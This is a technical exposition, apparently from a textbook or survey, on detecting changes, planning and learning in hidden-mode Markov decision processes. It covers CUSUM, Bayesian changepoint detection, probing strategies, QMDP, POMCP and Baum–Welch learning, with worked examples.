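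### Tests for a change

Instead of letting data fade at a constant rate, an agent can keep everything until a test indicates a change. The classic test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. It compares two known distributions, one for before the change and one for after. *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) gives the rule in one line:

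c_k = max(0, c_(k−1) + log[f₁(x_k)/f₀(x_k)])

Here f₀ and f₁ are the probabilities of the latest observation x_k before and after the change. The test raises an alarm when c exceeds a threshold. Before a change, c tends to fall, but it can't go below zero, so a long period without a change doesn't make the next one slower to detect.

In the example, the test for a switch from A to B amounts to keeping a count that goes up by one for each non-event and down by one for each event, but never below zero. The table gives the exact averages for several thresholds, with the delay measured from a count of zero.

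| Count that triggers an alarm | Mean steps until a false alarm in A | Mean delay after a switch to B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 135 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 560 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 2,265 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 9,090 | 9.4 |

Raising the threshold by one makes false alarms about four times rarer and adds about 1.7 steps of delay. This is a good bargain, and it reflects a general law. When false alarms are rare, the smallest achievable delay is approximately

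log(mean time between false alarms) / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. D is the average amount that one observation adds to the log-likelihood ratio once the change has happened. In the example it is 0.8 log 4 − 0.2 log 4, or about 0.83. For one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the delay is therefore 6.9/0.83, about 8 steps. The table shows that the true delay is a little shorter, by about 1.5 steps. This constant gap matters less and less as the threshold rises.

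*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal as the first optimality result for worst-case delay. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) credits Lorden with the lower bound on the delay and Moustakides (1986) with the proof that CUSUM attains it.

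CUSUM requires knowing the distributions before and after the change, which is a hard requirement to meet outside a factory. *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels* (2025) uses a CUSUM-type test for Markov chains that replaces the likelihood ratio with scores learned from data. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs* (2025) treats the decision to raise an alarm as a POMDP and uses reinforcement learning to find a stopping rule when the statistics are only partly known.

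### What a reset throws away

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) does not require knowing the new distribution in advance. The method tracks the probability of each possible run length, which is the number of steps since the last change point. For each run length, it predicts the next observation using only the data from that run. When the observation arrives, the method multiplies the probability of each run length by the likelihood of the observation under that run length's prediction. A hazard function gives the chance of a change after a run of a given length. That share of each probability moves to a run length of zero, and the rest moves to a run that is one step longer.

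This is a filter with the run length as the hidden variable. The number of possible run lengths grows by one at every step, so Adams and MacKay discard those whose combined probability is below a small threshold, such as one in ten thousand. They tested the method on 4,050 magnetic measurements taken during the drilling of a well, and it placed change points at the abrupt shifts between layers of rock. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) applied the method to bandits.

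Adams and MacKay assume that the parameters after a change are unrelated to those before it. That is reasonable for rock layers, but for an elevator it wastes what was learned about traffic patterns that recur. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) points out that the method keeps only the latest change point and disregards the identity of the current state. When the morning rush returns, the method can detect the change but cannot identify the current pattern as the morning rush.

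A filter over recurring modes keeps a model of each mode and of which modes tend to follow which. If the evening rush never directly follows the morning rush, the agent doesn't have to consider that switch. The filter assigns each mode a probability, so a few misleading observations lower the correct mode's probability only temporarily. If the agent instead resets fully whenever it detects a change, a false alarm erases everything it has learned.

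The generalized likelihood ratio test, which needs no list of modes, shows how much this can matter. For every possible change point, it compares the averages before and after with the overall average, and raises an alarm if two separate averages fit the data much better than one. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this test in a method called DAL, which adds a detector to an ordinary bandit learner and restarts the learner from scratch at each alarm. Suppose the event rate drops from 0.8 to 0.2 and the observed frequencies match these rates exactly. With the paper's threshold for 50,000 rounds, the test needs about 20 observations after the change if mode A had lasted 1,000 steps, and about 30 if it had lasted only 30. If both modes last ten steps, the average with a persistence of 0.9, the test raises no alarm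 at all, while the filter tracks such modes imperfectly but usefully.

DAL does well when the problem fits its assumptions. In simulations of nine kinds of bandit, Gerogiannis and colleagues found that it had lower regret than methods based on windows, discounting or scheduled restarts. Its advantage was largest when conditions stayed fixed for long periods and shrank when they changed often, because the detector missed more changes.

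Gradual drift is harder for a detector because it has no single moment of change. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared DAL with a discounting method that was given the amount of variation in the environment in advance. At the slowest drift, the discounting method had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one reward model and 3.4 times in another. When drift was fast, the discounting method had lower regret than DAL in two of the three models, because DAL's estimates became outdated before its detector had enough evidence to restart the learner.

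### When the agent's own actions hide the change

The calculations so far take the observations as given. In an MDP, the agent's policy determines what it observes, and therefore how fast it can detect a change. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, worked this out for a single switch between two known MDPs. Their main test is the Shiryaev rule, which updates the statistic

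S_n = (1 + S_(n−1))/(1 − ρ) × T₁(s, a, s′)/T₀(s, a, s′)

where ρ is the chance of a change at each step, and T₀ and T₁ are the transition probabilities before and after it. Up to a constant factor, S_n is the odds that the change has already happened. The rule is thus the HM-MDP filter for two modes, the second of them permanent, with an alarm threshold added.

The delay again depends on a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the divergence now varies with the policy. The policy that earns the most before the change may produce very little evidence that the change has occurred. Banerjee and colleagues demonstrate this with a shop that orders stock while customer demand switches to a different distribution. If the shop has two items in stock, it sells out whether customers want three or eight, so it can't tell these levels of demand apart. It would learn more about demand by holding more stock,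 but it would have to pay to store the extra items.

They therefore use two thresholds. While S is below the lower one, the agent follows the best policy for the old model. Between the two, it probes by choosing the action that best distinguishes the models. Above the upper one, it adopts the best policy for the new model. With room for 20 items, a shop that knew when the change happened had a cost of 4,057. A shop that watched passively and switched at a single threshold had a cost of 4,980, and the two-threshold rule reduced this to 4,579, so probing removed over 40% of the avoidable loss. An approximate planner that treated the problem as a mixed-observability MDP did slightly worse than the two-threshold rule, at 4,688. The most informative policy yielded 8.45 units of evidence per step, against 2.56 for the old model's best policy. With room for only ten items, the rates were 1.72 and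 1.17, and probing saved less.

In the extreme case, the current policy yields no evidence of a change. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) calls such a change dormant. For example, a robot joint may have weakened, but if the current task never uses that joint, the robot's movements have exactly the same probabilities as before. The divergence is zero, so watching the robot do this task will never reveal the fault, which will matter as soon as the robot gets a task that needs the joint. Nguyen and Huynh have the robot make short test movements, choosing those that most reduce the expected harm from a wrong diagnosis relative to the resources they use.

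Bandit players face a milder form of the problem, which is worst for efficient players. They soon stop pulling arms that look bad, so they won't notice when one of those arms becomes the best. Garivier and Moulines proved that if a player's regret grows only logarithmically when nothing changes, then it must grow almost in proportion to the number of rounds T, at least as fast as T/log T, when change points can occur. To avoid this, a player must keep testing arms that look bad, which adds regret even in periods when nothing changes.

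DAL uses forced exploration, which means that it tries a small set of actions on a fixed schedule, chosen so that any change would affect at least one of them. This lengthens the detection delay. If only one step in 20 provides evidence, an 8-step delay becomes 160 steps. Li and Hsieh (2026), in *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits*, address the same trade-off by exploring less over time. *Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention* (2025) proves a lower bound on the delay when a detector can choose its experiments. The bound has the usual form, but the largest divergence that any available experiment offers replaces D.

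To detect a change in an MDP, the agent must also reach the state where it occurred. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) extends the approach to problems with repeated episodes. At regular intervals, the method takes random actions for a whole episode and uses the results only to test for changes in rewards and transitions. Suppose one episode in 20 is such a probe, random actions reach a certain state at a certain step 5% of the time, and there are four actions. Collecting eight observations of one action there takes 640 probes on average, or 12,800 episodes, so a change that affects only that action will go unnoticed for a long time.

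The proof of DARLING's guarantee therefore assumes that random actions reach every state often enough and that changes are far enough apart. Almost all the experiments violated these assumptions, but DARLING still earned more than the competing methods on all ten test problems, which had up to about 660 changes in 50,000 episodes. One competitor was MASTER, previously the leading method that needs no advance knowledge of the changes. To detect a change, MASTER checks for rewards worse than theory allows in an unchanging world. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that its detector would need more than 10^19 episodes before it could trigger, and they found an error in the proof of its regret bound.

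### Wrong switching rates and missing modes

An exact filter can still be inaccurate if its model is wrong. Errors in the switching rate are often tolerable when the evidence is strong. In the example with modes A and B, a filter with an assumed persistence of 0.9 needs two non-events in a row to lower its belief in A from its plateau to below one half. At 0.99 it needs three, and at 0.999 it needs five, so underestimating the switching rate by a factor of 100 adds only three steps. Overestimating the switching rate causes false alarms. If mode A lasts a long time, the belief in A of a filter set to 0.9 will fall below one half by chance after about 19 steps on average. Both errors do more harm when the evidence is weaker, because each observation then does less to correct the assumption.

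A zero in the mode-transition matrix is more dangerous. If the matrix gives a switch from A to B zero probability and the agent is certain the mode is A, it will never come to believe the mode is B, however many non-events it observes. Modelers can avoid this by giving a small positive probability to every switch they can't exclude.

An agent can also infer the switching rate as it goes. *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (2016) shows that an ideal observer who doesn't know the rate must track a growing number of variables as observations accumulate. This number grows faster when there are more than two modes or when different switches have different rates. The paper also develops approximations that keep the number small.

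A mode missing from the list causes a different kind of error, because the filter only compares the listed modes with each other. Suppose a new mode C has an event rate of 0.95. Nearly every observation favors A over B, so with a persistence of 0.99 the agent becomes about 99% sure of A. It then expects 79 events in the next 100 steps and sees about 95, which would be very unlikely in A. The belief doesn't reveal this error, so the agent has to check its predictions against what happens, separately from the filter. If C instead has an event rate of 0.5, the belief moves back and forth between A and B, and the agent keeps switching between two policies that may both be wrong. A similar confusion can arise in games, where two opponents may play alike until a situation arises in which they act differently.

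Banerjee and colleagues suggest the generalized likelihood ratio test for detecting changes to a model that wasn't listed in advance. The designer specifies the smallest change worth detecting, and the test fits the new model and change point that best explain the recent data. After an alarm, the agent treats the estimated model as its new baseline and begins testing again. They expect this to work well if change points are far apart and the models differ clearly, but they report no results. For probing, they propose the action that maximizes the smallest divergence between the old model and any model the world might have switched to. A single candidate that resembles the old model can therefore largely determine the choice.

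## Choosing actions while unsure of the mode

The agent has to choose actions based on its belief over the modes. Acting as if the most likely mode were certain can fail badly, as in the tiger problem. The agent also has to consider that some actions reveal more about the mode than others, and that this information may be worth a lower immediate reward.

In an HM-MDP, the agent's situation consists of the visible state s and its belief b over the modes. Let V_n(s, b) be the highest expected discounted reward it can achieve with n decisions left. With no decisions left the value is zero, and otherwise it satisfies a Bellman equation on beliefs:

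V_n(s, b) = max over a of [Σ b(m) r_m(s, a) + γ Σ K(s′) V_(n−1)(s′, b′)]

The first sum runs over the modes and gives the average immediate reward. The second runs over the possible next states. K(s′) is the probability of s′ under the agent's current belief, and b′ is the belief the filter produces if s′ occurs.

Information matters in this equation only through b′, since no term rewards it directly. If an action has different effects in different modes, the next state will shift the belief toward one mode, and the agent can then make better choices.

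### When probing pays

Suppose there are two modes, A and B, and the agent has two turns left. On each turn it can either guess the current mode or probe it. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns −1, but the agent doesn't see these rewards, so guessing gives it no information about the mode. A probe reveals the current mode, earns −0.2 and uses up the turn. The mode may switch between turns, and there is no discounting.

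At a belief of 0.5, guessing on both turns has an expected reward of zero. If the agent probes first, it loses 0.2 but then knows what the mode was one turn ago. With a persistence of 0.9, its guess on the second turn is right 90% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so probing first yields 0.6 in total. With a persistence of 0.6, the second guess has an expected reward of only 0.2, which equals the amount lost by probing, so probing first is no better than guessing twice.

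Probing is also less useful when the agent is fairly sure of the mode. If b is the probability of mode A and p is the persistence, guessing A twice earns 2p(2b − 1) on average. With p = 0.9 and b = 0.8, this is 1.08, compared with 0.6 from probing. The agent should probe only when b is between one third and two thirds.

A longer horizon makes probing more attractive because one probe can improve several guesses. With three turns left and a persistence of 0.6, a probe followed by two guesses earns 0.04, slightly more than never probing. If the game continues indefinitely, the agent should probe at regular intervals. With a persistence of 0.9, the guesses after a probe earn 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, and the agent gets the highest average reward, 0.438 per turn, by probing every fourth turn. When modes last longer, each probe is worth more and the agent needs fewer of them. With a persistence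 of 0.99, it is best to probe every twelfth turn, for an average of 0.797.

### Why the value function has pieces

With two turns left and a persistence of 0.9, the best plan, depending on b, is to guess A twice, guess B twice, or probe and then guess the mode the probe revealed. Each plan's expected reward is a straight line when plotted against b. The value function is the highest of the three lines at each b, so it falls until b reaches one third, stays flat at 0.6 until two thirds, and then rises.

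The value function of every POMDP with a fixed number of steps has this general form, called piecewise linear and convex. A complete plan, which includes what to do after each possible observation, has a fixed expected reward in each hidden state. Its expected reward at any belief is the average of these numbers weighted by the belief, so it is a linear function of the belief. Choosing the best plan at each belief gives the upper edge of many straight lines, or of flat surfaces if there are more than two hidden states. A planner can store each piece as a list with one number per hidden state.

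Planning is difficult because the number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps. A plan for n steps consists of a first action and, for every observation that could follow, a plan for the remaining n − 1 steps. With A actions, O observations and P plans for the remaining steps, there are A × P^O plans for n steps. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so it has 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and over 14 million for four.

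Most of these plans are never the best choice. In the guessing game, 12 of the 15 two-turn plans can be discarded. For example, at every belief except 0.5, guessing A and then B is worse than guessing the likelier mode twice, and at 0.5 probing is better. To find such plans, a solver runs a linear program for each plan, which searches for a belief at which that plan beats all the others. *A Closer Look at MOMDPs* (Araya-López, Thomas and colleagues, 2010) reports that these linear programs take 90–95% of the computing time.

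Incremental pruning, a standard exact algorithm, reduces this work by discarding useless pieces as it combines the plans for different observations, instead of building every combination first. The combining step is still a major source of complexity. *Region-Based Incremental Pruning for POMDPs* (Feng and Zilberstein, 2012) speeds up this step by dividing the beliefs into regions and pruning each region separately.

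### One set of pieces for each visible state

If a general solver receives an HM-MDP in POMDP form, each piece it stores contains one number for every combination of mode and visible state. The road problem has three modes and eight visible states, so each piece contains 24 numbers. But the agent always knows the visible state, so it is uncertain only about which of the three modes is active.

In their 2001 work on solving HM-MDPs, Choi and colleagues therefore split the value function into components. Each visible state has its own set of pieces, and each piece has one number per mode. To build a new piece for state s, the solver picks an action a and, for each possible next state s′, one piece α_s′ from that state's existing set. The new piece's value in mode m is

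α(m) = r_m(s, a) + γ Σ Y_m(s, a, s′) Σ X(m, n) α_s′(n)

where the outer sum runs over next states and the inner one over next modes n. The solver does this for every action and every choice of old pieces, and then prunes each state's set separately.

Shorter pieces make each linear program smaller. Keeping a separate set of pieces for each visible state also lets the solver discard pieces that are best only when the agent is unsure about something it can see, such as whether a car is waiting on the left. A general solver keeps these pieces because it also considers beliefs the agent can never hold.

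Choi and colleagues combined this update with incremental pruning and point-based improvement. *Planning with Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a thesis from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, likens point-based improvement to a method for ordinary MDPs that makes quick partial updates between the slow full ones. Choi and colleagues found that their combined method used several orders of magnitude less memory and time than treating the problem as a general POMDP.

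Araya-López and colleagues measured the same kind of saving for mixed-observability MDPs, the broader class that includes HM-MDPs. In one test, a seeker tries to keep a randomly moving hider in sight in a maze. In the simplest maze, the split cut the time to plan ten steps ahead from 0.16 to 0.06 seconds. In a larger, U-shaped maze, it cut the time from 5,669 to 36 seconds and the size of the solution from 153,488 numbers to 1,120. The largest reported speedup, from 1,356 seconds to just under one, was in a problem where a robot has to work out which floor of a space station it is on. The saving arises in the same way as in HM-MDPs, although these problems aren't HM-MDPs themselves, since the seeker sometimes sees the hider and the robot's own moves change its floor.

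The split does little to help when the difficulty comes from the number of modes. Chadès and colleagues tested this on their finch conservation problem with SARSOP, a solver that updates the value function only at a sample of beliefs the agent could reach. With 81 visible states and two candidate models, the standard version took 423 seconds to bring its error measure below 0.001, and the version with the split took 19 seconds. With only two visible states but four candidate models, neither version reached that threshold in half an hour, and their errors were similar, at 0.066 and 0.055. Peron et al. (2017), in *Fast tracking stationary MOMDPs for adaptive management problems*, likewise report that solvers for such conservation problems converge very slowly on all but trivial cases.

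### A shortcut that never probes

*Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced QMDP, a popular approximation that avoids planning over beliefs. For an HM-MDP, QMDP first solves an ordinary MDP in which the agent can see the mode. This gives Q_m(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and mode m and then acting optimally while still seeing the mode. The agent then picks the action with the highest average value, weighted by its belief b(m) in each mode, Σ b(m) Q_m(s, a).

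This amounts to assuming that the agent is unsure of the mode now but will see it from the next step on. In the guessing game at a belief of 0.5, QMDP values a guess at 0 + 1 = 1, where the 1 comes from the second turn, when the agent is assumed to know the mode. It values a probe at −0.2 + 1 = 0.8. Since it values the better guess at 1 or more at every belief, QMDP never probes, however persistent the mode is and however small the penalty for probing. Starting from a belief of 0.5, it earns zero on average, while the best plan earns 0.6 when the persistence is 0.9.

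QMDP can still choose an informative action for reasons other than the information it provides. In the tiger problem it listens at first, because opening a door without knowing where the tiger is has an expected reward of −45, while listening has a reward of −1. The approximation also does less harm when the agent learns about the mode regardless of what it does. For example, people press elevator buttons no matter where the idle cars are parked, so a controller has little need to choose actions just to learn the mode. But in the stock problem of Banerjee and colleagues, a shop learns about demand only by holding extra stock, and QMDP would ignore the value of that information.

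### Simulating possible futures

An agent can plan from its current belief, act, observe the result and plan again, so it doesn't need a plan for every belief. The possible futures then form a tree that branches at every observation. *The Mixed-Observable Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator Problem* (Rosolia, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses such a tree for a vehicle that knows its own position but not its target's, such as a Mars rover looking for a rock sample. With two possible observations per step, a 20-step tree has over a million branches, so the paper also proposes a version that branches only every few steps. Branching every five steps reduces the tree to 16 branches, but the vehicle responds to new information less often.

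Partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, samples the tree instead of building all of it. The agent needs only a simulator that takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next state, an observation and a reward. Before each real action, the agent runs a fixed number of simulations.

Each simulation starts by drawing a hidden state from the agent's current belief. The simulation then moves down the tree, alternating between actions and simulated observations. At each point, the algorithm picks the action with the highest value of

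average reward so far + c √(log N / N_a)

where N counts earlier visits to this point and N_a counts how often the algorithm tried action a there. The second term favors actions that it has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly. When the simulation reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, the algorithm adds it and finishes the simulation with a simple default policy, such as random actions. It then updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the agent takes the action with the best average. The real observation determines which branch to keep, and the rest of the tree is discarded.

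Unlike QMDP, this method can account for the benefit of probing. In the guessing game, all simulations in which a probe reveals mode A continue in the same branch. With a persistence of 0.9, guessing A there earns 0.8 on average. After a guess, simulations from both modes share one branch, so no second guess earns more than zero on average. With enough simulations, the estimated value of probing therefore approaches 0.6. In general, the chosen action converges to the best one as the number of simulations grows.

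The original algorithm represents the belief as a collection of sampled hidden states, called particles. After a real action, it keeps only the particles from simulations that produced the observation the agent received. If that observation was rare in the simulations, few particles remain. Once none are left, the agent acts at random.

Hadoux and colleagues adapted POMCP to modes with explicit durations in two ways. In the structure-adapted version, each particle contains only the mode and its remaining time, since the agent observes the visible state. The exact-belief version replaces the particles with a belief computed by the exact filter and samples the starting point of each simulation from that belief. The belief then does not depend on the number of simulations, but the agent needs the actual transition probabilities and not just a simulator.

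### How well simulation works

Hadoux and colleagues compared the three versions by their average discounted reward over 1,000 runs. In a two-mode traffic-light problem, the differences were small. The problem has only eight visible states, so particles rarely run out. With 512 simulations per decision, the structure-adapted version did 5.6% better than the original, the exact-belief version 4.7% better, and the optimal policy 9.3% better. With 2,048 simulations, the exact-belief version did 10.5% better than the original, and the optimal policy 11.8% better.

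The sailboat problem on a 7 × 7 grid is harder because a boat that reaches an edge can be stuck there until the wind turns. With 16 simulations, the exact-belief version scored 88% higher than the original, and the structure-adapted version scored 14% higher. With 8,192 simulations, the gains were 26% and 21%. A version of SARSOP given an hour to compute its policy in advance did 34% better than the original, so planning in advance is the better choice for problems small enough to allow it.

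For larger problems, Hadoux and colleagues generated random environments with 50 states and 5 actions. The scores in the table are for 20 modes and were calculated from the percentages they reported.

| Simulations per decision | Original POMCP | Structure-adapted | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.33 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 1.76 |
| 128 | 0.63 | 1.27 | 2.27 |
| 512 | 1.23 | 2.13 | 2.55 |
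| 1,024 | 1.66 | 2.38 | 2.58 |

The exact-belief version gained 261% over the original at 128 simulations and 55% at 1,024. The percentage falls because the original improves with more simulations, while the exact-belief version has nearly leveled off. With 128 simulations, the exact-belief version outscores the original with 1,024. Its advantage also grows with the number of modes, from 123% with 5 modes to 185% with 10 at 128 simulations.

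Part of this gain arises because the original uses particles to track a state that the agent can see. Measured against the structure-adapted version, to isolate the effect of the exact belief, the gain is 79% at 128 simulations and 8% at 1,024. The exact filter therefore helps most when the agent has time for only a few simulations. It also adds little computing time, since a run with 1,024 simulations took 1.48 seconds with the exact belief and 1.15 seconds without it.

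The elevator results were less impressive. With seven floors and one car, the transition rules are slow to evaluate, so Hadoux and colleagues could test at most 32 simulations per decision within their one-hour limit. At 32 simulations, both adapted versions were 6.2% better than the original. With four floors and two cars, both were 27% better at 128 simulations. The optimal policy was too hard to compute for these problems, as it was for the random environments, so nobody knows how close these scores are to the best possible.

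In all these tests, modes lasted between one and five steps on average. The tests don't show how the methods compare when a mode lasts thousands of steps, as a rush hour does when the controller makes a decision every second.

### Why planning is hard, and when it isn't

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard. Later proofs extended this to finding a policy within a constant of the optimum. For discounted infinite-horizon problems, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given value. Chadès and colleagues showed that the fixed-length problem remains PSPACE-hard even when the state is fully visible and the mode never changes.

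These are worst-case results, and the number of modes in the proof by Chadès and colleagues grows with the size of the problem. So the proof doesn't show that planning is hard for the finch managers, who have four candidate models, or for an elevator with three traffic modes.

When there are few modes, the agent can plan on a grid of beliefs. With three modes and probabilities in steps of 0.01, there are 5,151 possible beliefs for each visible state, or 41,208 for the road problem. A grid that ignored the visible state and covered all 24 hidden states would need more than 10^24 points. The grid grows in proportion to the number of visible states but much faster with the number of modes, reaching about 5 × 10^21 beliefs per visible state with 20 modes. Explicit durations cause the same problem because the belief must also cover the remaining time.

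*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites an older result that is useful for HM-MDPs. Burago and colleagues (1996) gave a polynomial-time method for approximate planning when the hidden state determines the observation and at most a constant number of hidden states produce each observation. An HM-MDP with a fixed number of modes meets this condition, because the observation is the visible state and exactly one hidden state per mode produces it. Polynomial time can still be slow in practice. In the larger finch problem of Chadès and colleagues, a grid method still had an error of 3.84 after half an hour.

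Golowich and colleagues study a different condition, which allows noisy observations but requires them to be informative. For any two beliefs about the hidden state, the probabilities of the next observation must differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do. Here γ measures how informative the observations are, and a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. They prove that for a fixed γ, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, which means the number of steps is the problem size raised to a power that grows with the logarithm of that size. For a problem of size 1,000, this might mean 10^30 steps, compared with 10^301 for an exponential algorithm. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this class.

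Their proof relies on filter stability, which means that if two agents begin with different beliefs but then see the same observations, their beliefs become more alike. Golowich and colleagues show that, under their condition, the difference shrinks exponentially on average. An agent can therefore base its actions on a limited window of recent actions and observations, which greatly reduces the number of situations it has to plan for.

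HM-MDPs with more than one mode never meet this condition. One agent might be certain that cars are waiting on both sides of the road and that the left-heavy mode is in force, while another is certain of the same cars but the right-heavy mode. Their beliefs differ as much as beliefs can, but both agents predict the same observation, so γ is zero. An agent learns about the mode only from how the visible state changes over time. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a multi-step version of their condition would also make planning easier.

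The filter can nevertheless be stable in an HM-MDP. In the earlier example, events are more likely in mode A than in mode B, and the modes have a persistence of 0.9. If one agent starts out certain of A and another certain of B, their beliefs in A after both see five events in a row are 0.872 and 0.854. The possibility of a switch keeps either agent from staying certain, and the events then push both beliefs in the same direction. If the mode could never change, both agents would stay certain and never agree.

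Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, give a condition that HM-MDPs do meet. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule, using only the latest observation, guesses the hidden state correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever that state is. In an HM-MDP with M modes, the agent sees the visible state and can guess the mode uniformly at random, so it is right with probability 1/M. No rule can guarantee more, because the observation is the same in every mode. Dobson and colleagues prove that approximate planning takes quasipolynomial time for any fixed ρ, which here means any fixed number of modes.

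Their proof doesn't require the filter to forget. If the agent guesses the hidden state at every step, at least one of its recent guesses is very likely to be right, though it can't tell which. It therefore keeps a probability for each possible time of its last correct guess. For each of those times, it can compute its belief from the actions and observations since then. The agent therefore needs only a limited window of history and one short list of probabilities, even when the full belief depends on events from long ago.

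Dobson and colleagues assume that the observation determines the reward. This assumption suits elevators and roads, where the penalty depends on who is visibly waiting, but not the guessing game, where the reward depends on the mode and is hidden from the agent. The agent can compute the expected reward from its belief in either case, so the result may well extend to hidden rewards, but they don't prove this.

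The bound is also far too large to be useful in practice. For a problem the size of the road example, with 100 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and a permitted loss of one point in total, the proof uses a window of 64 steps, which allows more than 10^165 different recent histories. A grid of beliefs with steps of 1/80,000, roughly the precision the proof requires for its probabilities, would have about 26 billion points. With only three modes, the older method still needs far less computation.

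## Learning the modes from data

The filters and planners described so far need a model of how the world behaves in each mode and how often the modes switch. Usually a learner has to estimate this model from a record of states and actions. If the record included the mode at each step, the learner could estimate the model by counting. For example, the share of morning-rush minutes followed by another would be an estimate of the rush's persistence. But the record doesn't include the modes, so the learner has to estimate them and the model together.

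### The Baum–Welch algorithm

Choi and colleagues adapted the Baum–Welch algorithm, the standard learning method for hidden Markov models. The learner starts with a guess at the model and uses it to calculate how probable each mode was at each step. It then re-estimates the model by counting each step toward every mode in proportion to that mode's probability, and repeats until the model stops changing. Baum–Welch is an instance of expectation–maximization (EM), a general method for learning from data with missing parts.

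Calculating the mode probabilities directly requires summing over every possible sequence of modes, which *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Hybrid Models* (2021) calls intractable in most cases. With three modes and 100 steps, there are about 5 × 10^47 sequences. Baum–Welch calculates the same probabilities in only two passes through the record.

The forward pass calculates α_t(n), the probability of seeing the first t transitions and of mode n being in force during the last of them. It starts with α_1(n) = Π(n) Y_n(s_1, a_1, s_2) and continues with

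α_t(n) = Y_n(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)) Σ α_(t−1)(m) X(m, n)

where the sum runs over the modes m. This is the filter without the division that makes the belief sum to one. The backward pass starts at the end of the record and calculates β_t(m), the probability of all transitions after step t if mode m was in force at step t. It starts with a value of 1 for every mode at the last step, and then

β_t(m) = Σ X(m, n) Y_n(s_(t+1), a_(t+1), s_(t+2)) β_(t+1)(n)

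where the sum runs over the modes n. The product α_t(m) β_t(m), divided by its total over all modes, is the probability w_t(m) that mode m was in force at step t, given the whole record.

The backward pass matters because later data often reveal what happened at a change point. In the earlier example, an event occurs with probability 0.8 in mode A and 0.2 in mode B, and the persistence is 0.9. Suppose a step passes without an event after a long run of events. From the data so far, the agent gives mode A a probability of 0.63. If another long run of events follows, the two passes together raise this probability to 0.92, because the non-event was probably due to chance. If a long run of non-events follows instead, the probability falls to 0.20, because the mode had probably just switched.

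The learner then re-estimates the model from these probabilities. A step with w_t(A) = 0.92 adds 0.92 to the counts for mode A and 0.08 to those for mode B. The new value of Y_m(s, a, s′) is the total weight of mode m over all steps where action a led from s to s′, divided by its total weight over all steps where the agent took action a in state s. For the switching probabilities, the learner gives each possible switch from m to n after step t a weight proportional to

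α_t(m) X(m, n) Y_n(s_(t+1), a_(t+1), s_(t+2)) β_(t+1)(n)

and divides the total weight of switches from m to n by the total weight of mode m, leaving out the last step. The standard algorithm, as *An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Continuous-time Hidden Markov Models* (2021) presents it, uses observations that each depend only on the current hidden state. The version by Choi and colleagues uses transitions between consecutive visible states instead, so the first and last steps need separate formulas.

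Repeating these steps never makes the record less probable under the model, but the algorithm may stop at a local optimum. Small changes can't improve such a model, even though a very different one would fit better. *Phase transition for parameter learning of Hidden Markov Models* (2020) points out that Viterbi training, a shortcut that assigns each step entirely to one hidden state, generally doesn't reach even a local optimum.

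The result therefore depends on the initial guess. If all modes start out identical and equally likely at every step, each step counts equally toward all of them and they stay identical. Kwon and colleagues tested a version of EM on random latent MDPs with seven modes, 15 states and three actions. In a latent MDP, the mode stays fixed during each episode. The method settled on a wrong model and a poor policy from a random start, but with a good start it did as well as a learner that was told the true mode after every episode. An elevator designer could provide such a start by initializing one mode with heavy traffic from the lobby and another with heavy traffic toward it.

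### The 1999 traffic experiment

Choi and colleagues compared their own learning algorithm with a Baum–Welch algorithm for general POMDPs on the road problem, which has eight states, three modes and two actions. For the Baum–Welch algorithm, they expressed the problem as a POMDP. They used records of up to about 5,000 steps and stopped each run when no parameter changed by more than 0.0001. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random seeds and reported the median computing time and the median error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned and true models.

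Both methods did poorly with very little data and improved as the record grew, but the HM-MDP version improved much faster because it has fewer probabilities to estimate. Both models have 48 combinations of mode, state and action, so a record of 5,000 steps contains about 104 examples of each on average. From those examples, the HM-MDP learner estimates the probabilities of eight next states, while the POMDP learner estimates the probabilities of 24 pairs of next mode and state.

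The HM-MDP version also ran much faster. At each step, the POMDP version processes all 576 pairs of its 24 hidden states, while the HM-MDP version processes only the nine pairs of modes. Longer records did not always take more computing time, because both algorithms tended to need fewer repetitions on them. In larger tests, the HM-MDP version could learn models with several hundred states and a few modes, while the POMDP version did not finish in a reasonable time.

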